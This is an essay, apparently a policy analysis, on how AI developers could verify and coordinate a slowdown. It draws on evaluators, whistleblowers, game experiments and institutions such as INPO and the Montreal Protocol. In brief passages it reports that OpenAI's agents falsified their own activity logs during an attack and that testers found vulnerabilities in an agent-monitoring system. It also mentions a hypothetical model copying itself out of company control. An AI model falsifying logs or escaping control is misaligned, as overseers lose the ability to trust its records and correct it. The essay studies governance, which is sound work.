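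Suppose an agreement caps each training run at 10²⁶ operations, and a company has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 per cent of capacity, they together perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach the cap in about 29 days. Anyone who knows the number of chips can work out that the company could exceed the cap within about a month. To tell whether it has, they would also need to know what the chips were computing, since the same chips can also serve customers.

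*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) distinguishes verifying where computing power is from verifying that known computing power is not being used for a large training run. An agreement needs both, because even perfect monitoring of declared chips would not reveal an undeclared data centre. A separate chapter covers verifying that the results of model evaluations are authentic, and the report also discusses whether highly capable AI would make the verification mechanisms ineffective.

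Researchers have proposed many such mechanisms, but according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) there is limited clarity about how to combine them so that each covers the others' weaknesses. The report sets out options for several technical problems, which give some idea of what a working system would have to overcome:

- Somebody could tamper with the chips so that they evade monitoring, and inspectors would have to detect this across very large numbers of them.
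- An inspector might rerun a declared computation to see whether the result matches, but AI models can give slightly different outputs for the same input, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the company lied.
- An inspector might add up all the declared computations and compare the total with what the chips could have done. This becomes harder when the company performs some operations more than once.

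The report is about agreements between states, which may have to assume that the other side would tamper with its own hardware. American developers could start with something simpler, such as letting an evaluator read their internal records of which jobs ran on which chips. Those records would probably reveal a large unauthorised run unless the developer had falsified them.

### Company reports and outside audits

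Developers already publish risk reports on their models, but a rival has little reason to rely on a report that nobody else has checked. METR compared the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with a private version and other internal data. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game.

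Four competing developers have already accepted the same outside assessor, although for a study of risk and not of compliance with an agreement. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR test internal models and review non-public evidence about whether they could control their AI agents. The companies decided which of that evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control, and the report says they had no right to approve the industry-wide publication either.

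### Evaluators who work inside the companies

Embedded evaluators have continuing access to a company, much like an employee's, whereas an audit covers a fixed period and the company can prepare for it. Amodei calls embedding evaluators the key step for making any commitment to a slower pace verifiable. They would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as finished models. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), they would have desks, badges, company computers and direct access to staff.

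Anthropic committed to this in September 2026, and by 15 October six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that their access roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may challenge these publicly, without revealing the redacted content.

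METR was then the only evaluator with this much access, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, carries out narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

Sam Altman also promised that evaluators would have employee-like access at OpenAI, Outlook India reported. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the access falls well short of the promise. Apollo will have a team of six for four months, while Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. METR will begin by looking for misbehaviour in a single large training run. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal messaging system, and none of them is assigned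 to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

These assessments are useful for safety, but Anthropic could learn little from them about whether OpenAI was keeping to an agreed pace. OpenAI, by contrast, can read METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed. OpenAI has since published data on how well its successive models predict text, which Zvi considers an excellent sign. If the two companies agreed tomorrow to slow down, Anthropic would still be easier to check.

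The other developers are further behind. Google, Meta and xAI have signed the White House accord, which provides for independent evaluation, but that does not necessarily give outside evaluators continuing access to a company's work.

Even Anthropic's arrangement may be too small. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of procedure. Six people could probably confirm that a training run had not started before January, but they would have much more trouble finding every experiment in which a new model helped improve the next one.

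It also matters who pays the evaluators. METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, directly, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a company they do other significant business with.

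Rosenbacke and colleagues also object that these evaluators can only warn, whereas bank supervisors can issue orders. That is a serious weakness if the aim is to prevent an accident. It matters less for deterring a breach, because in the example above the rival punishes a breach by starting to race, so the evaluator only has to report what it finds.

### Employees who report breaches

Staff may notice a breach before any evaluator does. Suppose six people know that their company is secretly racing, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given month. The chance that at least one reports it that month is 11.4 per cent, just above the one in nine needed to deter cheating. If only three people know, the chance is 5.9 per cent. A large training run involves many people, so it would be hard to hide, but only two or three might know about a new algorithm.

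Fear of dismissal lowers these chances considerably. If 50 people know, but each has only a 0.2 per cent chance of speaking in a given month, the chance of a report that month is 9.5 per cent, which is not enough. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to Zvi, the stated reason was that they had in some way shared information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, he expects them to make other staff more cautious.

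The terms evaluators work under can help or hinder this checking. METR has asked for private interviews with staff. But under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. An employee can still tell Apollo where to look. If a breach leaves no other evidence, though, Apollo cannot report it publicly unless OpenAI confirms it.

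California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, protects some employees who report catastrophic risks or violations of the law. It might not protect an employee who reports a breach of a private agreement to slow down. Developers that wanted such an agreement to last could promise not to dismiss or sue anyone who reported a suspected breach to the evaluator, and could let the evaluator keep the person's name secret.

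### Rivals that inspected each other's missiles

Rivals far more hostile than AI companies have let each other inspect their weapons sites. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, as a case of rivals checking each other. The treaty banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors from each side counted missiles at the other's bases, watched them being destroyed, and permanently monitored the gates of one missile factory in each country. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles in about three years.

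This is encouraging because neither government had to trust the other's word, and because both accepted foreign inspectors at some of their most sensitive sites. The comparison works best for computing power, because large data centres, like missile bases, stay in one place and are hard to hide.

It works much less well for AI development as a whole. The treaty banned an entire class of missile, so finding even one after the deadline would prove a breach. Pacing would limit the speed of progress, so inspectors would have to measure a rate, and METR's study shows how uncertain such a measurement can be. A complete ban on training runs above a certain size would be closer to the INF case.

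Missile inspectors at a factory gate could learn most of what they needed by checking whether a container was big enough to hold a banned missile. A trained model doesn't have to be physically shipped, and a chip looks the same whether it is training a new model or answering a customer's question. An evaluator therefore has to examine the developer's work itself, which the missile inspectors mostly did not do.

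AI systems can also interfere with the evidence. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that OpenAI's agents falsified their own activity logs during the July attack. In October, METR reported that a three-week test, carried out with another research group, had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. An evaluator who relies on a company's logs needs some assurance that neither the staff nor the models have altered them.

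The INF Treaty's later history also suggests that inspections need to last as long as the limits do. Its on-site inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

### Would evaluators leak secrets?

The main objection to close access is that an evaluator who can see enough to check a developer can also see what its rivals would most like to know. Holland & Knight list trade secrets among the legal risks companies would have to manage in any agreement on pacing. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks.

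Leaks could also speed up the race. Anthropic removed from the published study most of the evidence METR considered most useful. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining exactly what was driving the acceleration would risk giving others "a roadmap" for going faster.

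Evaluators also create a security risk, since anyone who wants to steal a developer's secrets could attack the evaluator instead. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Ordinary security is part of the remedy. *How we protect confidential information* (METR, 2026) describes how METR restricts most services to approved devices, limits which programs its computers can run, and lets researchers see transcripts only from models they have permission to study. Anthropic's evaluators also work on Anthropic's hardware, which should make it easier for the company to control where its data goes.

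Another remedy is to keep some subjects off limits. Excluding model architecture protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also hides some algorithmic progress, which is already the hardest thing to verify.

A better remedy for a pacing agreement might be to publish less but let the evaluator see more. A rival only needs to know whether Anthropic exceeded the limit, not how it became faster. If the companies agreed in advance on the limit and how to measure it, the evaluator could examine everything relevant and announce only "within the limit", "over the limit" or "cannot tell". The companies would also have to decide what happens after "cannot tell", which METR's estimates suggest could be a common answer.

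The rival would then have to trust the evaluator's verdict without seeing the evidence. That is easier if the same evaluator has equal access to both companies, or if two evaluators reach their verdicts separately. The missile inspections were easier to trust because each government sent its own inspectors, whereas AI developers currently choose who inspects them. A developer would have more reason to believe a verdict on its rival if it had helped choose the evaluator.

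## What makes a coordinating body work

Rivals that want to share an evaluator have to agree on whom to appoint, what to measure and what happens after a breach. They could negotiate these terms each time, but companies and governments in other fields have often set up a coordination institution, a standing body or system of rules that gives its members ways to coordinate. Some of these institutions have worked well, while others have had little effect. Laboratory experiments help explain the difference, because an experimenter can change one feature of a group and keep the rest the same.

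### Why larger groups do worse

Many of the experiments use the minimum-effort game, which van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) brought into the laboratory in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Players choose an effort level from 1 to 7 without communicating, and each player's payoff depends on their own effort and the lowest effort anyone chose. In the version Weber uses in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, each extra level of effort costs a player 10 cents, and each one-level rise in the group's minimum earns every player 20 cents. Each player earns 90 cents if all choose 7 and 30 cents if all choose 1, but a player who chooses 7 when another chooses 1 loses 30 cents.

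Nobody can gain by free riding in this game, because a player who drops below the others also lowers the minimum. This makes it an assurance game with seven levels instead of two. Weber collects results from several studies, which show how much the number of players matters. The table gives the results after five rounds.

| Players in the group | Number of groups | Reached the best outcome | Fell to the worst |
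|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

The payoffs explain much of this. Raising your effort one level above the minimum increases your expected payoff only if there is a better than even chance that everyone else will do the same. With one partner, you need to be just over 50 per cent confident that she will raise hers. With five partners who choose independently, you need to be about 87 per cent confident in each, and with fifteen, about 95 per cent.

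Most groups of six, roughly the number of leading developers, ended at the lowest level, and once there they could not move back up, even with practice. Companies can talk to each other, and communication helps small groups, but Weber notes that large groups find it hard to coordinate even when they can communicate.

### Growing a group slowly

Weber started with two of 12 students playing while the rest watched. The others joined later, nearly always one at a time. Everyone knew that the newcomers had seen the lowest effort in every earlier round.

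In three of the nine sessions, effort stayed at 7 until all 12 students were playing. In two more, the full group kept its minimum at 3 or above for at least two rounds. The other four did worse. No group that started with 12 players kept effort at 7, and all five that Weber tested fell to 1. Slow growth therefore improves a group's chances but doesn't guarantee success.

In three further sessions, newcomers waited in another room and knew nothing about the earlier rounds. All three groups had fallen to 1 by the time they had eight members. Slow growth seems to work only if newcomers can see that the existing members have kept their commitments.

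People also tend to expand groups too quickly. In another of Weber's experiments, four participants acted as managers and decided when to add players. All four moved too fast at first, and effort fell. Two of them started over, added players more slowly, and ended with 12 players at levels 6 and 7.

Slow growth also helps when members can gain by free riding. In *Growing Groups, Cooperation, and the Rate of Entry* (2014), Ranehill, Schneider and Weber found that slowly growing groups cooperated more than fast-growing ones, and that both the original members and the newcomers were better off. Groups may not need a manager to control their growth. In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation* (2017), Yang, Xu and colleagues let players leave or merge groups, and in most cases large, efficient groups formed around a few committed players.

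This suggests that two or three developers should adopt a standard first, let others see their compliance record, and admit new members one at a time. But Weber's spectators could do no harm while they waited to join, whereas a developer outside a slowdown keeps training and may overtake the founders before they have a record. Starting small therefore suits a common safety practice better than a slowdown, unless the founders have a long lead.

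### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) added a shared danger in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Six players received €40 each and had ten rounds to put a total of €120 into a common fund. Each player could give €0, €2 or €4 per round. If the group missed the target, the players risked losing everything they had kept.

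A player who gave the fair share of €20 was sure to keep the other €20 if the group reached its target. If nobody gave anything, each player still had €40 but might lose it. That €40 was worth an average of €4 at a 90 per cent risk of loss, €20 at 50 per cent and €36 at 10 per cent, so groups did far better by paying at the highest risk and no better at 50 per cent. Yet even at the highest risk, only about half the groups reached the target, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*.

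Groups do much better when their members can state their intentions and know exactly how much the group has to do. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 chips, the first ten for 10 cents each and the rest for €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and made individual pledges, none of them binding.

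When the players knew that they needed 150 chips, eight out of ten groups avoided the loss. When they knew this but were unsure how large the loss would be, within a range of €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided it. But when the required number could be anywhere from 100 to 200, cooperation collapsed and all 20 groups suffered the loss. For 16 of them the loss was certain, and the other four had left themselves at least an 80 per cent risk of it.

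Suppose everyone has bought 20 chips, which makes the group completely safe. A player who leaves out her last chip saves €1, but she gives up its 5-cent payment and raises the risk of the loss by one percentage point, which costs her 15 cents on average. She gains 80 cents by cutting back. The chip was worth 20 cents to each of the ten players, or €2 in all, so the group as a whole loses by her decision, but every member has the same incentive to cut back.

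If the threshold instead lies somewhere between 145 and 155 chips, each missing chip adds ten percentage points to the risk. That costs the player €1.50 on average, so she keeps buying. By this reasoning, cooperation should fail once the range is wider than about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction with 500 students in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*.

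| Where the threshold could lie | Groups out of ten that avoided the loss | Players who bought at least as many chips as they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 for certain, and the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None, though one had a 7% chance | 18% |

Widening the threshold's range from 145–155 chips to 140–160 turned partial success into complete failure. Pledges also became much less informative. In the 2012 experiment, players pledged slightly more when the threshold was uncertain than when it was known, but their groups bought only about half as many chips. If chief executives disagree about when AI becomes dangerous, their public support for a slowdown is therefore weak evidence that they would carry it out.

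In these experiments, the groups that were unsure how much they would lose by crossing the threshold did best of all. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, applies the experiments to AI but incorrectly says that uncertainty about the consequences also makes cooperation collapse. For developers, the experimental result means that disagreement over how bad a catastrophe would be may matter less than disagreement over which model could cause one.

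Nobody knows how capable a model must be before it could cause a catastrophe, so fear of one probably won't keep developers cooperating. A coordinating body could instead set a limit that everyone can see and penalize developers for exceeding it. In the earlier example of a fixed limit of 164 on a capability index, a developer would know that reaching 165 would bring a fine, even if nobody knew whether 165 was dangerous. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend something similar for climate change because they think countries need enforcement when the danger itself is too uncertain to deter them.

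### Talking and punishing

Discussion helps people who are already willing to cooperate. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes another experiment with a collective danger, in which players did better when they could tell one another how they felt about the group's prospects. Cooperative players were less likely to give up when the shared fund fell behind. But communication had no effect on committed free riders, so groups that include them need another way to influence their behavior.

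*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, reports the best-known experiment on punishment. Groups of four received tokens and chose how many to contribute. Each contributed token paid 0.4 to every member, including the contributor, so the contributor lost 0.6 but the group gained 0.6 overall. Without punishment, contributions fell over ten rounds. When players could pay to reduce one another's earnings, contributions rose, and groups that kept the same members were contributing nearly everything by the end.

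People may reject a system of punishment at first but later come to prefer it. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, 2006), players chose before each of 30 rounds whether to join a group that allowed punishment or one that didn't. Only about a third chose punishment in the first round, but more than nine in ten did by the end, after seeing contributions collapse in the other group. So if developers oppose fines at first, that is weak evidence that they would still oppose them after trying an agreement without fines.

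Punishment has drawbacks. It takes money from the punisher as well as the target, and in some countries players punish the most generous members of their group. A developer that punishes a rival by racing also increases the danger for everyone, including those who kept the agreement. A body with the power to issue fines can avoid that problem by fining only the company at fault.

### What student subjects can show about companies

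Most of the players in these experiments were students who stood to gain or lose a few euros, whereas a developer may have billions at stake. We therefore cannot infer from the results how often companies will cooperate. The experiments are better evidence about what makes cooperation easier, because Barrett and Dannenberg's groups differed only in what they knew about the threshold and the loss. Successes ranged from 18 groups in 20 to none in 20, and an effect that large could well appear among companies too.

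A company also decides through managers and boards. Feri, Irlenbusch and Sutter (2010), in *Efficiency Gains from Team-Based Coordination*, point out that earlier research had studied individuals, although real coordination is often between teams. They found that teams coordinate more efficiently, which is encouraging for companies. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* reports a less encouraging result. In its experiment, with 630 students and a 90 per cent risk of loss, players tended to choose representatives who pushed the other side into doing more than its share. Shareholders may choose chief executives for the same quality, which could make it harder to agree on a fair division of the burden.

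The small size of experimental groups is less of a problem here than in most economic applications, because there are only about six to twelve frontier developers. *Ten Isn't Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment* reports that we can learn little from groups of ten about much larger ones when cooperation is risky enough. This is a serious problem for research on bank runs, where thousands of depositors decide separately.

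The biggest difference is that companies can write contracts, hire inspectors, buy insurance and lobby for laws. Three industries show what rivals and governments have done with such tools.

### Nuclear operators that inspect one another

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December, the companies that ran American nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every one of them joined. They feared that another accident at any plant would turn the public and regulators against all of them, which is why Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*.

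The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) writes standards for running nuclear plants and sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes engineers from other companies and spends roughly two weeks watching the staff work. INPO then rates the plant. It keeps the ratings from the public but reveals them at a meeting of the companies' chief executives, who dislike ranking last in front of their peers.

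The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has no power to close a plant. At Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, it had criticised management for years with little effect. In 1987 the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's board that its senior managers were to blame, and the chief executive and president left. INPO's inspectors, who came from rival firms, could find the problem, but they needed a regulator's backing to get it fixed.

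Plants became much more reliable after INPO began work. In 1980, the average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year. By the 2000s, it had fewer than one. Over the same period, reactors went from producing under 60 per cent of their maximum output to about 90 per cent. But every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare with members. The regulator also became stricter, and changes in electricity markets gave owners more reason to keep their plants running, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to INPO.

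INPO's inspectors did not catch everything. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO nor the regulator had noticed the damage during the years it took to form.

INPO had an easier task than a body that had to slow down AI companies would have. Most nuclear operators of the 1980s sold electricity in separate regions, so an operator lost no customers by helping another to improve. Safe operation also kept plants running and earning money. INPO is good evidence that companies can inspect one another's safety practices, but much weaker evidence that they can jointly give up a commercial advantage. A serious accident at one AI developer might harm the others, as it would among nuclear operators, though some developers could expect to gain customers from a rival's disgrace.

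### Insurance that the policyholders own

INPO's ratings also have financial consequences. Nuclear companies buy much of their property insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which its policyholders own. The insurer requires them to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when it sets their premiums. Federal law adds to this shared financial risk. If an accident costs more than the responsible plant's own liability insurance covers, the operators of all the other reactors must contribute more than $150 million per reactor at current rates.

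A mutual insurer can give rivals a reason to inspect one another. Suppose six developers own one in equal shares, and it covers $6 billion of damage from an accident. One of them neglects its safety work, which raises its chance of an accident in a given year from 1 to 2 per cent. This adds $60 million a year to the expected damage, but it bears only $10 million of that, and the other five bear $50 million. They therefore want inspections, and a surcharge of $50 million on any company that fails one.

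Insurance can also encourage carelessness, which economists call moral hazard. In the example, the careless company would have expected to lose the full $60 million without insurance, so insuring it without a surcharge makes carelessness cheaper. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's monitoring and pricing more than offset this effect. Critics have found insurers that undercharged for risk to win market share, or that encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information.

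Trout thinks a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, could improve safety by covering a few large AI developers against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. One reason is that a company can ignore any damage beyond what it could afford to pay. Trout does not expect such an insurer to appear unless a law makes developers buy the cover. Trout's employer insures AI, so it may gain from such a law, but the nuclear case gives the proposal some support.

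Insurance would be harder to use for a slowdown. The insurer would have to estimate how much each increase in speed adds to the risk, and charge the company more for that added risk than it gains by going faster. No insurer could pay for a catastrophe that wrecked the economy, so premiums wouldn't reflect the outcome that most worries supporters of a slowdown.

### A chemical industry code without penalties

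In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The Canadian chemical industry soon started a programme called Responsible Care, and the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, adopted it in 1988. Members had to commit to codes on pollution, accidents, transport and relations with local residents.

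Members reported their own progress, and the association did not at first require anyone else to check it. In principle it could expel a company that ignored the codes, but Andrew King and Michael Lenox noted in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that it had never done so.

King and Lenox compared members with non-members between 1987 and 1996, using the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the government and adjusting for size and type of business. Members polluted more than comparable non-members, and companies with worse records were more likely to join. Joining did not appear to speed up their improvement, and if anything, members improved more slowly than non-members.

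One explanation is that membership made a company look responsible whether or not it changed anything. That would attract dirty companies most, and the association had no way to make them improve. The comparison is imperfect because companies chose whether to join and may have differed in ways the data don't show. But Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reached a similar conclusion in 2013, using a method designed to deal with this problem. They estimated that the programme raised members' pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16 per cent.

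The same two economists found that it reduced accidents by roughly two-thirds. This is consistent with the rest of the evidence. An explosion is hard to hide, and it injures the company's workers and destroys its equipment, so a company gains by following good advice on preventing one, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. The codes seem to have worked where members already had a reason to comply, and failed where the association would have had to give them one.

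A programme of this kind could therefore help developers protect their models from theft, which each of them wants to do anyway, but it would do little to make them postpone a profitable model. The American association later required outside certification of members' management systems. This addresses the lack of checking, but a certificate for good management does not prove that a member's emissions are low.

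### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, damaged the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut the production and use of CFCs. A handful of chemical companies made most CFCs, but the treaty's obligations fell on countries, which then had to control their own companies.

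The Montreal Protocol's rule on entry into force reduced the risk of moving first. The treaty would take effect in 1989 only if at least eleven parties had ratified it and together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled. A country that signed early would therefore not have to make cuts while most of the market carried on. The same kind of conditional promise, with an equally precise condition, would help AI developers who face an assurance problem.

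The treaty also made it costly to stay out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later restrictions covered products that contained them. Barrett and Dannenberg explain that a country that loses more from such restrictions than it gains by free riding will want to join, as long as it expects others to.

The trade restrictions and the membership threshold support each other. Suppose that staying out of the treaty saves a country 3 units, and that losing trade with every other country would cost it 5. If members account for 40 per cent of its trade, staying out costs only 2, so it stays out. At two-thirds, staying out costs 3.3, so it joins, which makes the restrictions more costly for the countries still outside. With these invented figures, the penalty would be too weak to work if the treaty took effect too early.

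The members could also tighten the targets without waiting for every country to ratify a new treaty. They first agreed to halve CFC use by the late 1990s. In 1990 they agreed to phase CFCs out completely by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for rich countries up to 1996. Poorer countries had longer to comply, and a fund paid many of their costs.

Every member of the United Nations has now joined the Montreal Protocol. Countries have eliminated about 99 per cent of the substances it controls, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by around 2040. The treaty succeeded partly because chemical companies found substitutes sooner and more cheaply than many people had expected, and large producers such as DuPont could profit from selling them. AI developers have no comparable substitute for a more capable model.

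Compliance with the Montreal Protocol was fairly easy to check because CFCs stay in the air, where instruments can measure them. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, even though production should have stopped. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Compliance with an agreement on AI training would be harder to check, because no instrument can detect a secret training run from the other side of the world.

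A similar penalty for AI would deny outsiders something that only members can supply, such as advanced chips or access to large markets. Governments could do this more easily than companies, because a group of companies that refuses to deal with a rival may break competition law.

### The functions a coordinating body needs

Taken together, the experiments and the three industries suggest six functions for a coordinating body. The table rates the evidence that each one matters.

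| Function | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Settle a common standard | Groups succeeded when they knew the threshold and failed when the range was wide | Strong |
| Tell each member its part | Weber's grown groups held together only if newcomers knew what the others had done; with a known threshold, most players bought exactly an equal share | Fairly strong in the laboratory, little tested in industry |
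| Check compliance | INPO inspected its members and Responsible Care at first did not, but they also differed in other ways | Moderate |
| Impose a cost for breach | Punishment experiments and the pollution record of Responsible Care | Strong |
| Revise the standard | The Montreal Protocol tightened its targets repeatedly | Weak, because it rests on one case |
| Deal with outsiders | Trade restrictions and universal membership of the Montreal Protocol | Moderate, because substitutes also became cheap |

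The effects of inspections and penalties are hard to separate. INPO had inspections and the backing of an insurer and a regulator, while Responsible Care at first had neither outside inspections nor real penalties. We can't tell from these two cases whether inspections alone would have improved the chemical companies' record, though Peach Bottom suggests they might not have.

A coordinating body needs only the functions its policy requires. If developers agree to publish safety policies, someone only has to check that the documents exist. A fixed limit on training runs needs a clear standard, inspections, a penalty, and a way to deal with developers that refuse to join, but no one has to tell each company its part every month. A common pace needs all six functions. It also relies most on revision, the function with the least evidence behind it.

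Several organisations can share the work of coordination. In the nuclear industry, INPO inspects, the mutual insurer charges for poor performance and the regulator can shut a plant. This division helps when companies compete, because inspectors from other firms do not decide the punishment and so have less opportunity to use it against a rival.

### Does a crisis have to come first?

INPO and Responsible Care both followed disasters. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British research institute Chatham House, suggests that international rules for AI may have to wait for one too. It argues that the main parties understand the risks well enough but have little reason to cooperate, and that better summits would not change this. The United States doesn't want to restrain its own companies, China will not let outsiders examine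 confidential models, and smaller countries are afraid of losing access to the technology.

A crisis might make an agreement possible by shortening the time for decisions, weakening those who would block it, and making inaction look worse than cooperation. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led to international agreements on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter rules for banks and a new international body, the Financial Stability Board. In both cases, experts had understood the risks beforehand, but governments acted only after the damage.

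These examples show that a crisis can help, but not that one is necessary or sufficient. Bhopal was far deadlier than Three Mile Island, yet the American chemical industry responded with a code that it didn't enforce. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before ozone loss had caused any disaster. Scientists had alarmed people in 1985 by reporting a large hole in the ozone over Antarctica, but the negotiators did not yet have proof that CFCs had caused it. They could also build on a framework convention on the ozone layer that governments had adopted earlier in 1985.

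Historians also write more about accidents that led to new institutions than about those that did not. Without a count of both, we cannot say how likely an AI crisis is to lead to a working body.

Wilkinson and her co-authors recommend preparing before a crisis, because their case studies indicate that responses work best when institutions, experts and monitoring are already in place. They propose drafting treaties in advance, agreeing on unacceptable risks, giving government AI institutes formal powers in an emergency, and setting up private channels between rival countries. Without this preparation, a crisis would still lead to new rules, but they might be bad.

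Mengesha makes a stronger case for building early. Nuclear and public health authorities learned to coordinate over decades, partly from their mistakes, but an AI crisis might leave too little time or do too much damage for that kind of learning. Mengesha proposes a registry in which developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies record what they would do in specific situations, such as a model copying itself out of a company's control. Each developer would state what evidence would make it act, what it would do, and what resources it had set aside. A public authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts.

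Such a registry would give developers some of the knowledge that Stemplowska's account of feasibility requires. If a pause depended on five companies and the plans showed that two expected someone else to raise the alarm, the companies could fix this in advance. The registry would not make anyone keep to a plan, so Mengesha suggests that companies could deposit money and lose it if they failed to act. Mengesha also admits that companies may prefer vague plans, which leave them more room to bargain with regulators and competitors.

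Waiting is also risky if companies no longer gain by pausing once the danger is large, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A government could still force them to pause, but it would need inspectors and a usable definition of a pause.

Developers could do the easier work now, such as agreeing on definitions, testing methods of measurement and choosing evaluators. They could also draft an agreement that takes effect only when enough of them have signed, as the Montreal Protocol did. Penalties might have to wait until a crisis creates political support for them. But INPO took nine months to open after Three Mile Island and longer to inspect every plant. If the leading AI developers stopped work on the day of an accident and took nine months to open a similar body, a rival six months behind that kept working would overtake them before it opened.

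## What the existing bodies and pledges can and cannot do

The leading AI developers already belong to an industry body and have signed several pledges, and laws in Europe and some American states apply to most of them. Nobody designed these arrangements to slow AI development, but anyone who wants a slowdown or a costly common standard needs to know how many of the six functions of a coordinating body these arrangements already perform.

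### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In their announcement, *Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI launch Frontier Model Forum*, the founders planned to start with a public library of tests and benchmarks for frontier models. According to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023), a company that wanted to join had to develop and deploy frontier models, be dedicated to their safety, and be willing to share research and take part in common projects, but none of these conditions sets a minimum level of safety.

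The Forum's most concrete achievement is an agreement on sharing information, which all its members signed in March 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers three subjects:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards
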